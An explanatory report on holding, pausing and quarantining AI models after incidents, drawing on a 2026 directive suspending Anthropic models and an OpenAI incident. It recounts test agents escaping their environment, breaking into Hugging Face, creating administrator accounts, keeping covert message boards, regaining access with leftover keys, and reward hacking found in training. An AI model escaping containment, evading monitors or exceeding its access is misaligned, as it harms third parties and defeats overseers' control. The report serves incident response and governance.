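# Custody and transfer of AI systems after an incident

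## What must be held after an AI incident, and who holds it

Custody of an AI system means holding a model and its records under a duty to keep them secure, unaltered and accounted for. It matters after a model has harmed someone, taken part in an attack or broken a rule, when people have to stop the model, keep what is left, let investigators examine it and decide whether it ever runs again. No law yet defines custody of an AI model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies what must be preserved or when operation may resume. Custody today therefore depends mostly on company practice, and most of the rules under discussion are proposals.

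Much of the evidence comes from two episodes in the summer of 2026. On June 12, a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Perez recounts that access returned in stages, the last on July 1.

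In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and blocked its own researchers from accessing it (OpenAI, 2026).

### The parts of the system

An incident involves more than a model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, draw up an inventory of the evidence that investigators might need, and the technical report that OpenAI published on the July incident adds several things its responders had to track down. Put together, the list runs roughly like this:

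- Model weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever has them and enough computing power can run the model.
- Checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights from single points in training. An older checkpoint may well share the behaviour that caused the trouble.
- Derivative models, which someone has made from another model's weights or outputs, for instance by further training or by distillation (training a new model to imitate an existing one).
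- The harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions.
- Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services. These include any that the agents got or made for themselves: OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.
- Running agents, which are instances of the model at work inside a harness. Part of their state exists only in chip memory and in the text in front of the model at that moment, and it usually vanishes with the process.
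- Logs and other records, from prompts and tool calls back to the training data.
- Files that agents left on other people's systems. In July the agents had used an account on an outside storage service as a staging area, and OpenAI had to arrange for the preservation and removal of what was there.

The harness and the credentials matter because the model does not carry out actions itself. Perez distinguishes the model from the harness, the program that runs it. When asked to send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program that holds the mail account sends the email. This makes the system easier to stop in one respect, because revoking a credential or cutting a connection works on the program whatever the model produces.

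Locking up a model's weights can leave much of the danger in place. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. Sealing the first model's weights would not have prevented this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part in the intrusion, but OpenAI left the product running, so customers noticed nothing. The commercial version has safeguards that the company had switched off for the test. Leaving it running was a debatable decision, but in doing so OpenAI treated the system, rather than the weights alone, as what failed.

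### Why copying changes custody

A chain of custody is a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. A physical object can only be in one place, which helps confirm the record. But people can copy, move or alter digital evidence without a perceptible trace unless some mechanism prevents or detects this. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about computer evidence in general.

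The standard remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The hash comes out differently if anyone changes the file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing weights and datasets. Anyone holding the custodian's copy can then check its hash, and if it matches, the copy is the same as the one that went into storage. But a matching hash doesn't show how many other copies exist. Ruling those out would mean checking every disk the weights might ever have reached.

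A large model's weights can be stored on many disks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that many people have access to the weights because training takes an immense effort from many teams. It proposes giving access only to those who need it, for as long as they need it. This reduces the number of people who could have made a copy but doesn't show whether one of them did.

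Outsiders are less able to identify which model version a provider is running. *Silent Updates* (2026) tried to link each provider's latest public safety evaluation to the model version it currently serves. It did not try to measure changes in the weights, because providers of closed models give no access to them, and none of the providers in the sample disclosed how it routes requests among its models. An outsider can check that requests to a model's name no longer work, but not whether the same weights are served under another name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing tool "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it. Nobody offers it as a standard service yet, and the EU's AI Act does not define it.

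A different approach is to limit in advance where copies can be. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose "weight enclaves", isolated systems that would each sit inside a single facility and hold everything that needs direct access to the weights. A physical limit would cap how much data can leave, and anything larger would travel on encrypted physical media. This is attractive for custody because a drive is in one place and somebody can sign for it. It would also be expensive, and the draft notes that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a complementary measure, which it estimates is one to five years away, in which individual chips occasionally record a signed hash of the weights in their memory. Neither measure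 would find copies made before it was in place.

### Ownership, possession, control and responsibility

"Whose model is it?" can mean four things. Ownership is the legal claim to decide who may use, license or sell the model. Possession is having a copy of it. Control is the practical ability to run, change, copy or stop it. Legal responsibility covers the duties that follow an incident (to report, to preserve, to repair) and liability for the harm. Custody, as defined above, is possession plus one of those duties.

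Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case that shows how far these can drift apart. A financial advisory firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and in the end it triggers an unauthorised transaction. Suppose also that the model runs in a rented data centre, which their version leaves out. The four relations might then fall like this:

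| | Owns | Possesses | Controls | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Checkpoints, training data, training logs | Updates to the model and access to it | Faults in the model |
| Cloud provider | The machines | The deployed copy of the weights | Power, network, storage | Whatever contracts and official orders require of it |
| Advisory firm | Its prompts, tools and business data | Logs, prompts, records of tool calls | The agent's permissions and credentials | How it used the model |
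| Injured client | The lost money | Messages and account statements | Only its own account | Nothing: it holds the claim |

No party in the table has everything. Perez reaches the same conclusion about agentic systems in general, finding that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of a system but none of them can stop all of it, and that no single actor has the authority to do so.

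The last column is the least certain, because liability will depend on the contracts, the country and, above all, the cause. Poisoned training examples would point to the developer, while weak checks on the transaction tool would point to the firm. In the invented case, the developer can examine the model's internals and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm, working from its logs, reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator sees only outputs, reaches low confidence, and learns partway through that the developer has already updated the model. The best evidence about who should pay is therefore held by a party that might have to, which is a strong reason not to let possession alone decide who investigates.

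Responsibility can also shift without a change in ownership or possession. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, and a deployer that finds one must inform the provider and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting duty applies to the deployer instead, even if it neither owns nor possesses the model. The Act applies in stages, so these duties bind only once the relevant provisions take effect.

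### Pause, quarantine, handover and release

The usual terms for responses to an AI incident are too broad for describing custody. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early incident-response framework for AI developers, uses "model shutdown" for everything from taking a model off the market to destroying it. That grouping is reasonable for protecting users, but destroying a model also destroys evidence that taking it off the market could preserve. It therefore helps to use narrower terms and to specify which relations each one changes.

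A pause temporarily stops access, inference (running the model to get outputs), training or release without moving the model. It suspends control of the model for everyone or only for some people. It does not change who owns or possesses the model, or who is responsible for harm already done.

A quarantine isolates every known copy of a model so that nobody can run or move it without authorisation. Control passes to whoever gives the authorisation, who may be in another department of the same company, as seems to have happened in OpenAI's July lock-down. Possession changes only if the copies go to a different holder, and ownership does not change. A contract or an order may impose a new duty on the holder to keep the copies sealed.

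Handover means the transfer of custody, control or legal responsibility from one organisation to another. An organisation can transfer one of these without the others, so an agreement has to name the ones it covers. Ownership may also change, for instance by sale, but it need not. If the sender keeps a copy of the model's weights, both organisations possess them. The handover of possession is complete only when the sender deletes its copy, and the receiver cannot directly verify the deletion.

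Release from custody is the decision that ends a pause, a quarantine or a preservation duty (a legal or contractual duty not to alter or destroy evidence) and determines what happens to the model next. It is distinct from releasing a model to the public. Release changes responsibility because it ends the duty to hold the model. Control usually changes too, either returning to its former holder or passing to a new one. If the decision is to destroy the model, possession also ends, at least of the known copies.

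### Three awkward cases

A model can be offline but still in storage, as happened in June, when Anthropic's statement described removing access but did not mention sealing or deleting weights. Under these definitions that is a pause, though an unusually broad one, since the directive also covered the company's own foreign employees. A pause leaves the weights untouched but does not stop records from expiring. Anthropic had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. If that data is deleted after 30 days, a two-month pause would end with the weights intact but the logs of the disputed use gone, unless someone had also imposed a duty to preserve them.

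A harder case is a sealed model whose derivative keeps running. Under the definition, the quarantine holds, because a derivative is a different model and not a copy. But if the dangerous behaviour carried over in training, the quarantine has not contained it. OpenAI also stopped training and inference for derivative models, according to an entry dated July 25, and it would be wise to name derivatives explicitly in any quarantine order. It is unclear how many generations of derivatives an order should cover. Fingerprinting methods can support a claim that one model descends from another, but two models can also share a parent without either descending from the other. OpenAI described one of its internal models as belonging to the same family as Astra, which was then its upcoming model, but distinct because of different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.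 Whether to seal such siblings depends on what caused the incident, which is unlikely to be known on the day of the quarantine.

A developer can lose control of a copy of its model because it published the weights, a thief took them or a partner will not return them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their proposed corrections work only while the model stays under the organisation's control, and that restrictions on open-source models are "largely unenforceable". The developer may still own the model, but it cannot pause, seal or hand over that copy. The definitions cannot settle whether the developer is still responsible for what the copy does.

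The definition of quarantine covers only known copies, so a quarantine can meet the definition and still fail because the developer doesn't know about a lost copy. If the developer does know about it, the quarantine is incomplete and the developer should say so. A claim of quarantine therefore depends on the search for copies, and it needs to include when the search was done and where people looked. For example, by July 23 OpenAI had a report that all work with the model family had stopped and that the weights were locked, but on July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

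## Pausing a model: who can order it and what stays with the developer

A pause is the mildest response to an incident, because the developer can switch the model back on. But people use the word for several kinds of stop, so someone who orders one kind may get another.

### Four things a pause can stop

Stopping access shuts out some or all users, but the model may keep running for others. Stopping inference ends outputs for everyone, including the developer's own researchers. Stopping training prevents further changes to the model, but copies already in service keep answering requests. Stopping release keeps a new model from the public, but people inside the company can still work with it.

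The June 2026 directive restricted access. In July OpenAI stopped both training and inference for derivatives of the model it had sealed. That year OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request. Perez explains that the request rested on voluntary agreements between the company and a government testing body, not on a binding order. Training pauses can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic disclosed only in August that it had rolled back some training of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

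An announcement of a pause can mean little unless it specifies what has stopped and for whom. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the company's most serious level of cyber capability. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

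Perez argues that the image of a kill switch hides most of the problem, because a stop depends on institutions as well as equipment, and proposes four questions to ask about any stop:

- What can people technically interrupt, how quickly, and what damage might the stop itself do?
- Who has the authority to stop it, through what process, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify stopping?
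- Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest the stop?

It is easy to decide who may stop an escalator and when. Anyone present may press the stop button, it works at once, and nobody needs training to see that a trapped person is a reason to press it. Even so, when a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

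Pausing an AI agent is technically hard, too. Perez lists six places to halt one: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. A halt at any one of these is only partial. If the model's provider stops new outputs, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the agent loses one tool, its program may try another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it doesn't reverse emails or payments already sent.

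### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The department restricted Fable 5 three days after the launch.

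The government seems to have begun with an informal demand. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) relays an Axios report that officials contacted the company at 1 pm Eastern time on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models or face licensing restrictions. Anthropic says the written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after that deadline. On this account, the company had 90 minutes to act before the order, but The Irish Times says it had 90 minutes to comply with the order. The figure appears to come from the company's side in every version, and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

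The directive was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and Business Standard carried its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees there. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

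Perez calls the directive's legal basis unstated, but Bloomberg reports that the letter cited laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Lutnick did not explain why these two models needed restricting, so Anthropic knew which laws the government was relying on but not what the government had found.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Commerce used a power over foreign access, and Anthropic suspended the models worldwide because it could not sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could comply with the same directive through a much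 smaller pause.

As far as outsiders know, the government's case concerned a jailbreak (a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had reported. The administration presented the order as a national-security measure, and a US official told the Financial Times that a patch could resolve the matter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a jailbreak was not trivial if it made a cyber weapon usable.

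Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It considered the recall disproportionate and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

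Several outside experts sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who had seen the research behind the decision. He thought some findings were valid but saw "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this". Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. This is a strong argument that the order was unfair to Anthropic, but a weaker one that Fable 5 was safe, since a regulator who took the danger seriously could have paused the rival models too.

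The choice of export control is harder to defend. Toner objected that it kept allied governments from using the models just when they were supposed to use them for cyber defence. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, accepted that national security requires discretion but criticised "the absence of any meaningful process". The lack of published reasons also made it easier to suspect the administration's motives. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were litigating over the label. The administration denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly linked the two disputes.

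Of the four questions, the one about technical means had a clear answer, since Anthropic could cut access within hours. The parties disagreed about authority and about how much evidence a stop requires. Perez, though, saw the dispute as mainly about whose knowledge counts, that is, who has the last word on whether a model is safe.

### Powers to order a pause

The Commerce Department used export law because no American AI statute gave it a more direct power. An executive order issued earlier in June had set up voluntary vetting of new models before release and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Perez found the same gap in most of the forty instruments mentioned earlier. The seven that count as binding give a public authority the power to order a halt, oblige a private party to halt a system, or require developers to build in a way to do so. Only three of the seven, in the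 EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system already running.

The count somewhat understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty entries are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem. If they counted as one entry, the total would be seven of twenty-eight. Several other entries are company policies or technical standards, which have no legal force. Perez also left out laws about older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of these include powers to stop a system. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is unsafe to operate.

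The main public powers, together with the leading American proposal, compare as follows:

| Power | Who gives the order | What the order can restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals | Used in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Availability of a general-purpose model on the market | Available since August 2026 |
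| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central administrative agency | Operation of a service, by emergency shutdown | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Competent state agencies | Operation of a system, by suspension or recall | In force since March 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Access, inference or the whole system | Bill |

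Article 93 is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different products) rather than to a system built on it. It lets the Commission require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

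This is a power over the market, so it is much better suited to stopping release and customer access than to stopping training or internal use. The Commission could not have used it to withdraw the internal model that OpenAI sealed in July, because that model was not on the market. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, but only the people overseeing the system can use it, and no public authority can order them to. Deployers must suspend their own use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, but they often have to rely on the provider's information to judge that.

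The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further, since its signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model on their own initiative if its systemic risks are unacceptable. But each signatory judges its own model's risks. Korea's law has a more independent trigger, imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that the law would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no particular body is responsible for using it.

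### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on July 23. Part of the motive was the June episode, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", as Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

The sponsor's July 13 draft of the bill covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies above both thresholds would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

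The sponsors wanted responses short of a full shutdown. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated scheme, starting with slowing the model down or giving it less computing power. Further steps would include disabling one capability, suspending the system, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk that stopping a model would disrupt critical infrastructure.

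An emergency order has a stricter condition than the rest of the scheme: the Secretary must determine, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has already occurred. Any of these would count, if it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
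- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company carries out the order and confirms that it has done so. The department then checks, by inspecting the site if necessary.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. Unlike the European fine, these penalties have no overall ceiling. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the European ceiling of 3 percent is $300 million. The higher American penalty would reach that amount in fifteen days.

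A company can petition the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the pause continues in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. This is more process than Anthropic had in June, but the draft sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for lifting it. Perez recommends that emergency orders lapse after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, which would put the burden of acting on the government rather than the company.

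The bill might not have covered either of the incidents its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale. That argument might succeed, but a company facing $20 million a day would contest it.

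The Fable 5 case fits even less well. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and when a person tricks a model past its safeguards, the model is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. Fable 5 also fails the revenue test, unless the word "technology" in the bill covers a company's whole line of models, because it had been on sale for three days and had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The Secretary could fix the revenue problem, because the bill lets the department revise which companies and systems the law covers. The department could not revise the definition of an incident, so widening that would take another act of Congress.

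Other critics doubt that the power would be useful even where it applies. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough against an intrusion. This objection is persuasive for an attack that lasts hours, but less so for a pause like the one in June, where the concern was continued access to a product. Thierer also expects companies to treat the federal standard as a target and stop competing on safety once they have met it. Perez objects that the bill names no measures at the processors, the power supply or the servers, and does not specify the order in which a company should apply those it does name.

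On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as chair of their caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. Until such a law exists, an American agency that wants to pause a model has to use a power meant for another field, as Commerce did, or ask the company to pause it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

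Perez also studied past incidents in a May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The snapshot held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. Perez then removed 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

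In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from:

- private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product (76);
- orders by agencies or executives (58);
- court orders (41);
- platforms or cloud providers cutting the system off (34);
- technical cut-offs inside the system (32).

A literal kill switch was therefore the rarest kind of stop, and a company's own decision was the most common. In 2016, for instance, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages. This reliance on companies makes a gap in their policies more serious. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding development or deployment, but do not cover halting a model that is already running.

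For each incident without a stop, Perez also asked whether one had been feasible. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. This supports Perez's main argument that stopping AI is mostly a problem of law, but the result depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, even though reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. Someone who gives that fact more weight would classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

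The pattern also reverses for agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision. Where a stop was missing, the gap was legal in 87 percent of cases for non-agentic tools but only 14 percent for agentic ones. The second figure comes from 35 incidents, most involving vehicles and robots. Only six of the technical gaps involved software agents, the systems most like those in the July intrusion. The snapshot also predates both of the summer's episodes. The dataset is therefore weak evidence about pausing a frontier model.

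The finding that most harmful systems keep running is probably sound for the incidents in the database, but the division into legal and technical gaps is much less certain. The database lists things that went wrong, so a harm that someone quietly prevented is less likely to be in it. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, which raises the share of unstopped incidents. The two models agreed in about 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

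### What stays with the developer

A pause is usually thought to transfer no custody, and the events of June largely support that view. The directive regulated who could use the models, and the accounts by Bloomberg, the Financial Times and CNN describe no transfer of weights or records to the government. The Kill Switch Act would work in the same way. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would remain responsible for carrying out an order, and the bill would give Homeland Security no direct access to the company's servers. An inspector could visit to check compliance but would not take the model.

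The bar on Anthropic's own foreign staff complicates this, because it affected the company's control over the models. Foreign researchers at Anthropic could no longer lawfully work with the models without a licence. A developer normally decides which of its employees work on a model, but while the directive was in force, Anthropic shared that decision with the Commerce Department. Transfers also required a licence, so Anthropic could not have moved the weights to a site abroad or placed them with a foreign custodian without one.

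The objection is right that the department had gained part of the control over the models. It could veto who used them and where they went, though it could not run or change them itself. But Anthropic kept custody. It still held the weights, and its American staff could lawfully keep working with them, which they had to do to build the new safeguard that preceded the models' return.

A broader bar could also affect custody. If the people who guard a developer's weights and maintain its logs were all foreign nationals, an order like the one in June would leave the company with a model that nobody on hand could lawfully look after. The government would then have to license those employees or find someone else. Gold reports only that the June order barred some of Anthropic's employees, so it is hard to tell how close the company came to this. An agency could avoid the problem by exempting the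 people responsible for security and records, or by naming substitutes in the order.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic had full custody in June, because the directive imposed only part of a custodian's duty. It required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from the models, which is one part of keeping them secure. As reported, it did not require Anthropic to leave the models unaltered or account for copies, and the eventual fix depended on Anthropic being free to change the system. An order under the Kill Switch Act would come with a preservation duty, so it would bring the developer closer to being a custodian of its own model.

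## Quarantine: finding and sealing every copy

A quarantine takes more work than a pause because the developer has to find and seal every copy of the model. The main example is OpenAI's lock-down of the internal research model behind most of the July intrusion. That lock-down was company practice, and the technical controls that could strengthen the next one are mostly recommendations.

### OpenAI's lock-down by date

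A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At 17:37, the company's responders began to stop ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability in which the agents were running. The main steps were:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19–20 | Stopped the active ExploitGym runs, then blocked all new ones |
| By July 23 | Had reports that every job using the model family had shut down and that the weights were locked |
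| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference related to the model, and to its derivatives |
| July 29 | Shut down one more checkpoint of the same family |
| No date given | Moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began rekeying (replacing the encryption keys) |

On July 19, the responders blocked only the test that had set off the alert. That was sensible at the time, because they had not yet connected it to Hugging Face. But the block didn't prevent anyone from running the same model on something else, and OpenAI didn't have reports that the weights were locked until three days later.

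OpenAI covered part of this gap with a broader pause. Immediately after the incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. The pause applied to every such run, whichever model it used, so it worked without a complete list of copies. A developer that doesn't trust its list in the first hours should probably start with a pause like this and narrow it later, although it will interrupt a lot of unrelated research.

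The July 25 entry is puzzling because, if every job using the family had shut down by July 23, none of the model's own training or inference should have been left to stop. OpenAI did not explain this. The second step may have been a standing ban on new runs, or the first shutdown may have been incomplete.

On July 28, OpenAI announced that it had locked down the prototype, and the next day it shut down the additional checkpoint. The announcement could still have been accurate, because it was about the prototype and the checkpoint may have belonged to a sibling model. But a customer or regulator who read it would reasonably have assumed that no close relative of the prototype was still running.

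OpenAI did not report finishing the last step. The technical report, published on August 26, states only that the rekeying had begun. The word "quarantining" appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day.

### The checkpoint of July 29

Something was still sending requests to the late checkpoint, and OpenAI has not explained why it took until July 29 to find the source. The source may never have been on the list of things to shut down, or it may have been on the list and someone mistakenly reported that it had stopped.

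A developer with an incomplete list of copies has to search its systems for any that nobody recorded. If the developer instead relied on a mistaken report, it needs a check that doesn't depend on people's word, such as a program that detects what every server is running.

Locking the stored weights might not have stopped this checkpoint in either case. To run a model, a server first loads the weights into the memory of its chips. If someone then changes the permissions on the stored file, the loaded copy can keep answering requests until the process ends. Responders therefore need to search both the disks and the running processes and compare the results. A process running a checkpoint that is missing from the storage list is a sign that the list has other gaps.

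The checkpoint was also one of the easier copies to find because, unlike a file on a researcher's disk, it was running and had traffic. Finding it six days after the reported shutdown is a reason to doubt that the first search for stored copies was complete, though it isn't evidence that other copies remain. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the find, since outsiders would probably not have learned about it otherwise.

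Better tools may shorten the delay. OpenAI is developing company-wide software to find and halt evaluation jobs by type of job, agent or test. As described, it would cover only evaluations, so training runs and stored files would need something else.

### Material left by earlier agents

OpenAI had already tried a smaller clean-up before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Agents had been using an internal server, meant for distributing software packages, as a message board. On July 5, after their activity crashed the server, the company took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. Tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents running on the internal research model set up a new board.

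OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the first board existed. The habit of looking for such a channel was probably in the weights by then, so cleaning the server while leaving the model in use did not remove it.

On July 19, agents running on a different model regained administrator access because of files that earlier agents had left in storage. A quarantine order should therefore cover what the agents wrote as well as the model they ran on.

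Responders seal a file by copying it to storage that no model can read and then removing the original. Investigators need the files, though deleting them outright would be quicker. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

Deleting a file that contains a stolen key doesn't stop the key from working. The agents held a signing key that let them create new administrator credentials at any time, so deleting their accounts one by one would not have kept them out. The owner has to replace such a key so that systems reject anything signed with the old one.

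Traces on other organisations' systems are the hardest to list. On July 28, OpenAI knew of four accounts on four outside services that its models had used in the incident, and a few more from other evaluations. Outside researchers have kept finding more activity. According to a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. Other researchers linked the agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, which hosts software packages.

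OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings, but it acknowledged some of the other incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly. A developer's own records are therefore not enough for listing what its agents left elsewhere, and the developer should give outsiders a way to report what they find. OpenAI's list of weights may be more complete, because a company can search its own disks much more easily than a stranger's wiki.

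### An inventory with lineage

Finding every copy is much easier if the developer kept a good list before the incident. RAND, an American research institute, includes a central inventory in its catalogue of security controls for model weights, but the control refers to models in production. OpenAI's internal model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so an inventory limited to production models could have omitted it and all its checkpoints.

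The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, offers guidance closer to what a quarantine needs. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends that developers keep a record, called lineage, of where every checkpoint or pre-trained model used in training came from. The record should also cover models made by distillation and small add-ons that adjust an existing model. The paper also recommends that developers store and verify the checkpoints that training produces.

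Suppose a developer trains a model and saves checkpoint A, then trains further and saves checkpoint B. Agents running on B cause an incident. By then a second team has trained B further to make C, and a third team has distilled C into a small model, D. An order to seal "B and its derivatives" covers B, C and D but not the earlier checkpoint A, which may already have the behaviour that caused the incident. Lineage records let a responder quickly look up the models B came from and the models made from it, whereas without them, finding D depends on someone remembering the third team's work.

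To be useful in a quarantine, each entry would need roughly the following:

- the checkpoint's hash, its parent models and the training run that produced it;
- every place where a copy is stored, including backups;
- the people and programs that can read it, and the keys that open it;
- the servers running it now.

Such records are tedious to keep and have some predictable weak points. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, different teams usually handle initial training, later training and deployment, and they store the model in separate infrastructure between stages. A team that passes a model on can easily leave its own copy behind. Distillation is even harder to trace because the new model's file contains no link to the old one. The only link is whatever record someone kept of which model's outputs went into the training data.

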